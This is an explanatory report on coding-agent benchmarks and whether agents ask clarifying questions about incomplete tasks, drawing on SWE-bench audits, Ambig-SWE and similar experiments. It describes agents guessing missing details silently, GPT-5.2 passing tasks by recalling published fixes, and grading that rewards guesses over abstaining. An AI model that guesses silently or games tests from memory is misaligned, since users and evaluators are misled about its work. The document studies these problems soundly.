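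Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers choose data, training methods and models partly by these scores, so models can learn to guess from the grading. *Designing for Doubt* makes a similar case for agents and calls the resulting incentive "compliance bias". If they are right, an agent's habit of continuing without asking may come from benchmarks where asking never raised the score. This is plausible, but the SimpleQA experiments show only which behaviour the grading favours. To show that the grading caused the habit, researchers would have to train models under different grading rules and compare them.

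### Three distortions

When an agent is forbidden to ask questions, or nobody answers them, its score understates its ability on tasks where an answer would have helped. Model B can solve 74% of the tasks with a user present, but its reported score is 50% or 58%. Neither setup lowers the score on tasks where the user couldn't supply the missing details.

Lucky guesses overstate reliability. A fifth of Model A's successes, 0.12 out of 0.60, come from guesses about missing details.

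Memorised guesses are harder to detect, because they succeed every time the benchmark runs. A model that had seen the scikit-learn pull request in training might reproduce the exact warning that the hidden test requires. That would raise g on public benchmark tasks but wouldn't help with a company's private code, because the model wasn't trained on its pull requests.

The score also barely reflects how well an agent asks questions. If r equals g, as it roughly does after a canned reply, the formula reduces to (1 − u) × f + u × g, and the ask rate drops out. An agent that notices a missing detail and asks for it then has the same expected score as one that never notices. If questions end the run, asking can only lower the score, however good the question. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that when agents took no action, they had nearly always either asked a question or failed silently, and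 a resolve rate counts both as zero.

### The objection from unattended use

Some people leave agents to work overnight or in automated pipelines where nobody can reply. For them, a test that allows no questions resembles real conditions, and a score from a test with a helpful user would be misleading. Kalai and colleagues concede that their own proposal to state the penalty for errors in each question also departs from real use, since users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers.

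*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a score is valid only for a particular inference, which the evaluator must specify first. A score under a ban on questions can support the inference that a given model, in a given scaffold, will complete a certain share of similar tasks when nobody answers questions. This inference holds only if the user's tasks leave out details about as often as the benchmark's do, and the missing details are about as easy to guess.

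Even for unattended work, the agent with the higher pass rate may not be the better one. If two models each attempt 100 tasks overnight, and asking a question ends the attempt, Model A might produce 60 correct results and 40 wrong ones, while Model B produces 50 correct results, 18 wrong ones and 32 questions. If a correct result earns one point and a wrong one loses one, Model A scores 20 and Model B scores 32, assuming that an unanswered question does no harm beyond the delay. Model B scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong result is more than about 0.45 points. Someone who has to find 40 faulty patches among 100 might well set a higher penalty than that. *Designing for Doubt* cites a more extreme case, in which graders for web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card number.

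A fair name for a score measured under a ban on questions would be "unattended success rate, questions forbidden", reported with the name of the scaffold. "Coding ability" would be too broad, because Model B solves more tasks than Model A when someone answers its questions. A company that used this score to choose an agent for programmers who are available all day to answer questions would pick the wrong model.

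## What human reviewers found in benchmark tasks and passing patches

A ban on questions matters more when more of a benchmark's tasks leave details out. Several groups of programmers have read the tasks in SWE-bench and its successors to find out how many do. Others have reviewed patches that pass the hidden tests to see whether a project would accept them.

### The 2024 annotation

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers who knew Python to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. Both scales ran from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or 3 meant the task should be thrown out. The developers had to pass an onboarding test first. They didn't have to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get familiar with them.

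OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings. By that standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, then picked 500 of the remaining tasks (about 540), keeping as many of the hardest ones as it could.

The 38.3% figure probably overestimates the share of issues a competent programmer could not act on, because a severe rating from one of three reviewers was enough to flag an issue. OpenAI calls the filter overzealous. At least 22.8% of the tasks (61.1 minus 38.3) had suspect tests even though no reviewer found the issue seriously underspecified. An agent reading one of those issues would have little reason to ask anything, whether or not its scaffold allowed questions.

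GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the filtered one. Scores also rose within groups of similarly difficult tasks, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### How tests come to demand unstated details

Developers write the hidden tests to confirm their own fix, often after a discussion that the agent never sees, and have no reason to allow for other fixes. The scikit-learn deprecation warning is one result, and tests that depend on a function's name are another. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user wanted diagrams to show type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

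Tests can also cover more than the issue describes. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three faults in one function. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which gives both examples, reports that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed on the other two.

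*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which a date field crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The issue mentions only stopping the crash, but the test passes only if the code returns the exact string "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably return whatever the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, and that patch would fail the test.

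Letting agents ask questions wouldn't help much with some of these tasks. The person who reported the crash had no view on "0-0-0", and nobody could have named `get_annotation` before the developers wrote it. Only someone who had seen the fix could supply these details, so a simulated user given only the issue text could not. In the SymPy task, though, a maintainer might well have mentioned the other two faults if asked.

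### Faults that remain in SWE-bench Verified

Estimates of how many bad tasks remained after the filter range from about 5% to 23%. The lowest comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved. They checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid because the issue was unclear or the test was too strict. At that rate, the unsolved tasks alone would make about 6% of the benchmark invalid. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved brings the total to 10%, so they put the error rate at 5–10%. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, repeats this estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

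OpenAI's 2026 audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked functions that the description didn't mention.

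OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of these faults and partly because models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, though the issue contains no explicit request for it. The model's reasoning includes a remark that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1. Guessing from memory like this inflates a score, and on this benchmark it can look like good judgement about an incomplete task.

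Aggarwal and Hu report the highest figure, flagging 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as overly strict. They had two language models judge whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail each task's tests, and flagged a task only if both models agreed that one would. On tasks classified from earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 23% includes tasks where most agents happen to make the choice that the tests require, which may be why it exceeds the other figures.

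The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. These rates are rough real-world counterparts to the chance of guessing a missing detail and the chance of solving a complete task. The flagged tasks are also harder, but the gap stayed above 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. An agent that passed a flagged task may have guessed the detail, worked it out from the code or remembered it.

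To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair, including wrong patches. When they loosened tests in the same way for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed. The difference is good evidence that strict tests reject working code, but they present the resulting gains of up to 12 percentage points as an upper limit.

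### Rewritten issues in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's builders tried to prevent missing details. They rewrote each issue as a problem statement, drawing on the commits and the pull request and adding any information that seemed to be missing. They then added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where the tests call new functions or classes, an "interface" section that names them.

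In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The problem statement explains why the existing sources, Amazon and ISBNdb, are not enough. The requirements name the function to write, list the fields to store, and specify that the server may fall back to Google Books only if the request sets two specific options. The problem statement doesn't mention those options, so without the requirements an agent might well have used Google Books whenever Amazon had no result.

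GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description and 8.4% with only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That is likely, but the requirements in the full description may also help an agent plan a large change, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The agent had no one to ask in either setting, so the experiment also can't show how much of the loss a few good questions would have recovered.

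The rewriting did not catch everything. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious ones. Investigator agents judged 200 of them broken, with a researcher making the final decision, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some prompts left out requirements "not reasonably inferable" from what the agent could see, and some were wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an Open Library task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed the description would have no reason to ask about it and would fail the test.

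Scale AI and Reflection AI have since repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Many of the changes only corrected the grading software, but in 141 tasks the main fault was a test requirement that the instructions never stated. The engineers decided that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the original fix added, the instructions must state that behaviour, but not how to implement it. They repaired 119 of the 141 tasks, mostly with short additions such as an exact value or string, and discarded the other 22. In general, they dropped a task if its test depended on how the original developers had written the code, because stating that would give away the solution.

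When engineers in the review corrected a task, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed. This check, which the earlier annotations lacked, directly tests whether the instructions contain enough information, rather than relying on a reader's rating from 0 to 3.

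In one repaired task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. No earlier agent setup had solved the task. With an added instruction to drop the extension, all five systems in the comparison solved it. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the full revised set of 642 tasks.

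### What filtering removes

Filtering and rewriting tasks makes a ban on questions fairer, because an agent with complete instructions doesn't need to ask any. Judging by the 99.4% result, the best agents now rarely fail such tasks.

The same work removes the tasks that would show whether an agent knows when to ask. The 38.3% of tasks that OpenAI's reviewers called underspecified comes to about 650 issues, written by real users who had left something out. An evaluator interested in clarifying questions would have wanted to keep many of them and add someone to answer the agent's questions. Brand and Denain describe what remains as a "somewhat biased subset" of real programming, with clear issues and well-defined solutions. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that their setup measures whether a model can implement a change from detailed instructions, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. They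 call the version without requirements "potentially interesting".

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends treating issues as users wrote them and curated specifications as separate conditions, because solving one is a different task from solving the other. Benchmark builders could then report results for both. At present, a researcher who wants to study the questions agents ask has to remove details from curated issues, as Ambig-SWE does with issues from SWE-bench Verified.

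### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

A patch can follow complete instructions and pass a fair test, and the project still may not want it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a review of such patches. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether to merge each one or request changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from a model.

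Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

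The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it ignored the project's standards. The form had no category for a wrong guess about a missing detail, so such a guess could be recorded as a failure to solve the issue, or as poor quality if the missing detail was a convention. The review shows that passing tests is a weak guide to whether a project wants a patch, but it doesn't show how many rejected patches resulted from details the agent should have asked about.

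METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after comments from a reviewer. The agents also got no answers to questions before they started, which can provide the same information as a reviewer's comments. METR also expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without the projects' usual automated checks, and all the patches came from a single scaffold. The newest model in the review was more than a year old by the end of 2026.

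One of METR's results appears to conflict with the audits of the tests. In a side check, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate well above 10%. The standards also differed, because Aggarwal and Hu counted a patch as rescued if it passed looser tests, while a maintainer could still reject such a patch for other reasons.

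An earlier, smaller review suggests that missing task details are not the main reason for rejection. METR (2025) gave 18 issues from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Inspect's standard agent. METR's staff read the issues first and judged that none needed private knowledge to solve. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. An agent could have learned these expectations by reading more of the project's existing code, without asking a question.

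### Grading the decision apart from the code

A small experiment in 2026 recorded an agent's decision separately from whether its code passed. The evaluator built a toy project in which a queue for returned goods and a warehouse queue share the code that handles priorities. The task was to add a new priority called "expedite". In one version, the ticket and the project's policy limited it to returns. In another, they applied it to every queue. A third version left open which queues it covered, so an agent could defend either a local change or a change to the shared code. In that version, the evaluator's rule was that the agent should ask one question and stop.

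When the ticket specified the boundary, the first two agent setups followed it in all 12 runs. When the ticket left it open, three setups made three runs each. In five of those nine runs, the agent asked about the boundary and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, twice for returns only and twice for every queue. All four patches passed every test. The tests could only check that existing behaviour still worked, because writing a test for the new behaviour would have required deciding where the boundary was.

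A ban on questions can't explain these four silent guesses, because every prompt for the undecided version included a tool for asking and an instruction to use it if ambiguity prevented a defensible implementation. The agents may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and thought their choice was defensible anyway. The test results don't show which happened. A benchmark that used only those tests would have counted the four guesses as successes and the five questions as failures.

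Nine runs are too few to establish how often agents ask questions. Even if all nine had come from the same agent, a 95% confidence interval for the ask rate would be about 27% to 81%. But they came from three setups that differed in model, scaffold, prompt and permissions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 asked in all three of its runs, while two Codex setups with different GPT models each asked in one of three. Any of those differences, or chance, could explain the gap. All nine runs used the same invented ticket, and asking first was the evaluator's own policy.

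## Experiments on software issues with details removed

Ambig-SWE, the experiment that the shortened Astropy issue comes from, is better controlled and much larger than the test on the toy returns project. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents the same 500 issues, in the same scaffold and with the same hidden tests, and varied how much information the agents had and whether they could ask questions. They posted the first version of the paper in 2025 and presented the final version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

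### Three settings

GPT-4o summarised each SWE-bench Verified issue under instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much detail that a coding agent could not solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original issue's words and 9% of its specific names. Half of the summaries kept at most 3% of the names.

In the Full setting, the agent gets the original issue and the comments that developers exchanged about it, and cannot ask anything. The paper calls this the traditional SWE-bench setup, although that setup leaves out the comments. In the Hidden setting, the agent gets only the summary and cannot ask anything. In the Interaction setting, it gets the summary and can question the simulated user, who has the original issue, the developers' comments and a list of the files that need changing.

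The Interaction prompt tells the agent that the user has held back helpful details, makes asking for them the first step, and limits the agent to three exchanges. Vijayvargiya and colleagues required questions because most agents otherwise asked none.

All the agents ran in OpenHands. Three used Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5), and three used models with downloadable weights (Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder). Each agent could take up to 30 steps per issue, except those using Sonnet 4 and Qwen, which could take up to 100.

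### How much the answers helped

All six models solved more issues when they could ask a user questions than when they couldn't, and they solved the most when given the full issue text. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that asking produced a relative gain of up to 74%. For example, an increase from 20% of issues solved to 35% would be a gain of about that size.

The table below gives resolve rates for the three settings. The values in the Hidden column are minimums, most of them derived from the fact that no model gained more than 74%. Most values in the Full column are derived from the share of its Full score that each model reached by asking.

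| Model | Hidden, at least about | Interaction | Full, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 41.8% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 26% | 46% | similar to Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 23% | 39.6% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 15% | 26.8% | 34% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8% | 4.9% | 9% |

The Hidden rates are surprisingly high, given that GPT-4o was supposed to make the issues unsolvable. Qwen still solved at least a quarter of them. Some of this success comes from skill at searching the code and reproducing errors, and some may come from memory of the published fixes.

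The evidence that asking helps is weakest for Sonnet 4 because its sample in the Hidden setting was smaller, at 100 issues. If asking did not help, a difference as large as the one measured would still occur about 3% of the time. For each of the other five models, the figure is about 0.2% or lower.

When they could ask a user questions, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku reached about 80% of their Full scores. One passage in the paper overstates this as recovering 80% of the performance gap between Hidden and Full. For Sonnet 3.5, that gap was at most 27 points, and asking closed at most 17 of them, or about 63%.

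Sonnet 4 reached only 61% of its Full score. It solved far more of the complete issues than Sonnet 3.5 did, but hardly more of the shortened ones when it could ask about them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that current training does not prepare capable models to use what a user tells them. They may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that three exchanges cannot restore everything in an issue that has lost four fifths of its words, and the details still missing lower a better programmer's score more.

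Hidden and Interaction also differ in more than one way. The Interaction prompt tells the agent that details are missing, which might make it search more carefully even if nobody answered. The simulated user also has the developers' comments and the list of files to edit, neither of which was in the issue. Some comments may discuss the fix itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify the extra information by pointing out that real users often know more than they write down, but few users who report a bug know which files need to change.

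Another setting could have used the same prompt with a user who replied "I don't have that information" to every question. Comparing it with Interaction would have shown the value of the answers alone. The 74% is the highest figure for any of the six models, and it reflects the combined effect of a warning that details are missing, an order to ask, and a well-informed user who replies at once.

### File locations, and two figures that are easy to misread

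The simulated user could name the files to edit, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the issues where an agent learned the file locations with those where it didn't. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.52% of the issues where it learned them and 37.94% of the rest.

The scores of 37.94% and 59.52% both come from the Interaction setting, so the agent was asking questions in both groups. *The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026), a blog post for Codex users, presents the lower figure as the score without questions and the higher one as the score with them, then estimates that running Codex unattended lowers the score by about 20 percentage points. The right comparison is between the Hidden and Interaction settings, where asking questions raised Sonnet 3.5's score by at most 17 points.

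The 59.52% figure is also shaky. Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations for only 9% of the issues, or about 45 if all 500 count. The agent also chose when to ask for locations, so those issues may have differed from the others. If it tended to ask for them when the rest of the problem was clear, it would have done well on those issues even without them.

Every model except Qwen resolved a larger share of issues when it obtained file locations from the user. Haiku's resolve rate rose from 25% to 37% and Deepseek's from 5% to 13%. Sonnet 4, which is better at finding the right file unaided, rose only from 44% to 47%. Qwen fell from 47.6% to 40.2%. In the transcripts, Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen receive the locations and then search the code for the same information. This is good evidence that Qwen wasted effort, but the seven-point drop could easily be chance, because Qwen obtained locations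 for fewer than a fifth of the issues.

The paper's figures for Sonnet 4 are also slightly inconsistent. The model's two rates average 44.5%, but the section on question quality gives 41.8% for the same setting. The corresponding figures for Qwen and Sonnet 3.5 match to within half a percentage point. The mismatch is too small to affect the main findings, but it is a reason to give little weight to the difference between Sonnet 4 and Qwen.

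### What agents asked

Agents that had to ask differed a good deal in what they asked. One shortened issue says that Astropy's `InheritDocstrings` fails to handle properties. (A docstring is the description a programmer attaches to a piece of code. `InheritDocstrings` copies descriptions from a general class to more specialised versions of it, and a property is a value that a class computes on request.)

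Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, but the simulated user had no information about any. Deepseek asked what `InheritDocstrings` was for and how it currently worked, which it could have learned by opening the file. Haiku asked where the code was and what exactly went wrong. It learned the file's location, and it was the only one of the three to learn what behaviour the user wanted, because the user gave it the actual complaint, that a property redefined without a description did not inherit one.

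To compare the models across all the issues, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much the agent's information differed from the original summary once it included the user's answers. They converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculated the distance between them. Llama gained the least information by this measure, at 0.101, and asked the fewest questions, an average of 2.6 per issue. Qwen gained the most, at 0.179, and averaged 6.0 questions, while Sonnet 4 gained 0.171 and averaged 4.0 questions.

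This measure counts all new information equally, whether or not it helps with the repair. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku gained almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and new they were, and every model except Llama scored around 4. So most of these models could get useful answers once they had to ask, and the differences in their results came largely from what they did afterwards.

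Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the efficiency of the Claude Sonnet models to exploring the code before asking questions. These agents read the code, worked out what they could and asked only about the rest, even though the prompt listed asking as step one and exploring as step two. Qwen and Deepseek asked straight away, including about details that were in the code. Deepseek's questions were often too technical for the person who reported the bug to answer. Haiku asked three questions in much the same form whatever the issue.

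The benefit of exploring first is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Sonnet 4 needed 4.0 questions, a third fewer than Qwen's 6.0, but the summary gives the reduction as 50%, and *The Silent Guessing Problem* repeats this as half the questions. The Sonnet models also didn't always find what they could have found on their own. Sonnet 4 got file locations from the user on 28% of the issues.

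### Encouraging agents to ask

Requiring agents to ask questions shows how much the answers help, but not whether the agents would have asked without being told to. To test this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave each agent either the full issue or the summary at random and let it decide whether to ask.

The experiments used three prompts. The "neutral" prompt already invites questions, telling the agent to ask concise, targeted ones if any part of the issue is unclear or lacks critical details. The moderate prompt tells the agent to check carefully for missing information before attempting a solution, and to skip questions only when it is sure the details are complete. The strong prompt states that the agent's success depends on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities can matter.

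The first figure in each table cell is the ask rate on shortened issues, where asking was appropriate. The second is the ask rate on complete issues, where asking was supposed to be unnecessary.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
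| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Sonnet 4 was the only model that both missed fewer needed questions and asked fewer unnecessary ones under the strong prompt. It missed 44% of the needed questions with the neutral prompt and 18% with the strong one. Its results with the moderate prompt were almost the same as with the neutral one.

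Sonnet 3.5 responded much more strongly to the prompts. The moderate prompt raised its ask rate on shortened issues from 19% to 91%, but also led it to ask unnecessary questions about a quarter of the complete ones. Compared with the moderate prompt, the strong prompt only added more unnecessary questions. A developer who tested only one prompt would have concluded that Sonnet 3.5 rarely asks questions if that prompt was neutral, or that it asks annoyingly many if it was strong.

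Llama asked questions about almost every issue once the prompt gave it some encouragement, so its asking did not indicate whether an issue was complete. Deepseek asked less the more the prompt encouraged it to, and nobody has explained why. Qwen asked no questions under any of the three prompts.

These ask rates determine how much of the benefit from answers an agent would get. If the issues an agent asks about are typical of the rest, an ask rate of 56% yields about 56% of the gain it got when it was made to ask. Sonnet 3.5 would get about a fifth of its gain under the neutral prompt and nine tenths under the moderate one. Qwen would get none, although it had the highest resolve rate of the six when it was made to ask.

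The experiment counts a missed question whenever the agent asks nothing in its first three turns on a shortened issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose this cutoff because models that don't ask early rarely ask later. The cutoff still fits badly with their praise for exploring first, because an agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked an excellent question would be counted as not asking. A later cutoff might have raised Sonnet 4's ask rate somewhat.

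The scoring also marks agents wrong for not asking about a shortened issue or for asking about an original, though either can be the right decision. Agents solved a fair number of the shortened issues without help, so some of those didn't need a question. Some of the originals have tests that check for details the issue doesn't state, so asking about those issues can be reasonable. These scoring errors are probably too small to change the overall conclusions about Llama or Qwen, but they mean that no agent could or should reach 100%.

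### Why the agents stayed silent

The Hidden prompt didn't mention questions, and the agents still didn't ask any. An explicit ban therefore cannot fully explain why agents guess instead of asking. OpenHands' canned reply cannot fully explain it either, because an agent sees that reply only after it has written a message.

This does not show that bans have no effect, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues never compared the number of questions with and without a no-question instruction. Such an instruction could not reduce Qwen's ask rate, which was already zero. But Sonnet 4 asked about more than half of the shortened issues when the prompt mildly invited questions, so a ban could have lowered its rate. The same ban might therefore do harm with some models and not with others.

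The Hidden prompt may also have discouraged questions indirectly. It lists five steps, from exploring the code to checking edge cases, and none of them involves the user, so an agent that follows the list has no occasion to ask. The agent might also infer from the format that the run is automated, although the prompt is written in the first person ("Can you help me...") by someone who seems to be available. The Hidden setting alone therefore can't show whether an agent stayed silent out of habit or because it reasonably concluded that the situation didn't call for questions.

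The second experiment is more informative because its prompts invited questions, so an agent that took them at face value had permission to ask and someone to ask. Haiku still asked no questions on 97% of the shortened issues under the neutral prompt, and Qwen asked none on any of them under any prompt. The remaining explanation is something in the models themselves, unless they didn't expect anyone to answer.

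Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that Qwen learned this behaviour in training. They describe it as "seemingly following a set protocol of approaching SWE-Bench style issues", which fits its searches for files whose locations it had just received. Their explanation is plausible because developers train coding agents on large numbers of tasks like those in SWE-bench, where passing the tests earns the reward and usually nobody is there to answer a question. Such training doesn't teach a model when a question would help. *Ask or Assume* also describes current agents as largely optimised for autonomous execution.

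Still, none of these experiments examined or changed Qwen's training. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a user who answers questions and one without, and compare how often they ask under the same prompt. An easier test would give Qwen vague requests that look nothing like a GitHub issue. If Qwen asked questions about those, that would strongly support the protocol explanation. CLARITI, the training method that Vijayvargiya and colleagues developed later, rewards questions that help with the task, but they built it to produce better questions, not to explain the lack of them.

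Qwen asked no questions under the other prompts, which could mean that it noticed the gaps and carried on anyway, or that it never checked whether the issue was complete. It can write questions, since it asked more than any other model when it had to. But the compulsory prompt also told it that details were missing, while under the other prompts it had to notice this itself. A prompt that pushed harder for questions might help a model that notices gaps but doesn't ask about them, but it would do little for one that doesn't notice them.

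One of Qwen's transcripts from the Hidden setting suggests a third possibility. The shortened issue concerned two-digit years, which software has to assign to a century, and the code used a cutoff of 70. Qwen clearly recognised that the issue left something open, since it spent part of its reasoning on what the issue might be referring to. Without exploring much of the code, it went through the conventions it knew, from internet standards to the practice of other systems, decided that the cutoff was arbitrary, and wrote a correct fix.

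Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that this could reflect thorough knowledge of programming standards. It could also reflect some memory of the project's actual fix, as when GPT-5.2 recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter. A model that partly remembers the fix has less reason to ask. Its memory also raises its score in the Hidden setting, so asking may help more on private code than it did here. Repeating the experiment on issues written after the models' training would show how much memory reduces their tendency to ask.

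### Vague issues written by people

Real users leave out details differently from GPT-4o. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared GPT-4o's summaries with SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had rated as underspecified. The real issues more often contained code, error messages, links and steps for reproducing the fault, mixed with unfinished thoughts. In one Django issue, the user complains that a command sends its output to the wrong place, and names the functions and the option involved. A Sphinx user thinks it "would be nice" if the tool could "automagically" collect the variants of a function. But some real issues have as little detail as any of GPT-4o's summaries. In one SymPy issue, for example, the user says only that printing for a certain kind of function needs implementing.

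Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not run the experiment on these issues because no verified complete versions of them exist. Without those, the simulated user would have had no reliable source for its answers, and there would have been no Full score for comparison. The artificial issues make the experiment possible, but they probably make agents look better at spotting gaps than they are, because a two-sentence summary with no code is more obviously incomplete than a page of error messages that omits the expected behaviour. They probably also exaggerate the value of answers, since GPT-4o removed far more than most people leave out, and the simulated user had all the removed details. The paper acknowledges that real users may be less cooperative.

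A separate benchmark, BouncerBench, tests whether models recognise the naturally vague issues. Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?*, asked models to rate the 1,699 issues that OpenAI's reviewers had rated, on nearly the same scale, and told them explicitly that they could not ask for clarification. Rating an issue as vague or impossible counted as rejecting it, and by the reviewers' ratings 650 issues deserved rejection. The best model, o4-mini, rejected 26.8% of these, GPT-4.1 12.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.0% and the small open model Gemma 3 only 1.7%. The models wrongly rejected at most 5.4% of the acceptable issues. Most of them saw only the text of the issue, but access to the code didn't help. Codex, running o4-mini with less reasoning, could read the project's files but did so for just 2.4% of the issues, and it rejected 21.5% of the vague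 ones. The benchmark used the same overzealous standard as OpenAI, so some of the 650 were probably workable. Even so, rejection rates this low suggest that these models often failed to see a problem at all, since they only had to judge whether the issue was clear, with no patch to write and no instruction to get on with the work.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the detection and resolve rates are probably out of date. Scale Labs' *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests long coding sessions with a user, reports that strong newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 start well even from vague instructions and keep going until the user has revealed all the requirements, while weaker models start badly and give up early.

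## Tests that give the agent a simulated user to ask

Ambig-SWE covered only software issues, and its summaries left out so much that the gaps were often obvious. Several benchmarks from 2026 remove smaller details, leaving gaps that are easier to miss, and some cover office work and everyday apps as well as code. The agent can question a simulated user, and in most of these tests it has to decide for itself whether to ask.

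### How LHAW makes a task incomplete

LHAW, which Pu and colleagues at Scale AI released in February 2026, turns complete tasks into incomplete ones in three steps. First, a language model splits the task's text into pieces that could be removed. It labels each piece as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (a rule or threshold), an input (where the data is) or context (background such as company jargon). It also scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning how much harm a wrong value would do, and for guessability, meaning how easily an agent could recover the right one. The priority of a piece is

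criticality × (1 − guessability)

The exact name of an output file scores 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An input file scores at most 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing a folder.

In the second step, the model deletes one or two pieces or replaces them with looser wording. One office task requires sky-blue (#87CEEB) header cells in a spreadsheet. After deletion, the agent reads only that it should change the header's background colour. A vague version replaces the colour with "a specific shade of blue", and a generic one replaces it with "an appropriate color".

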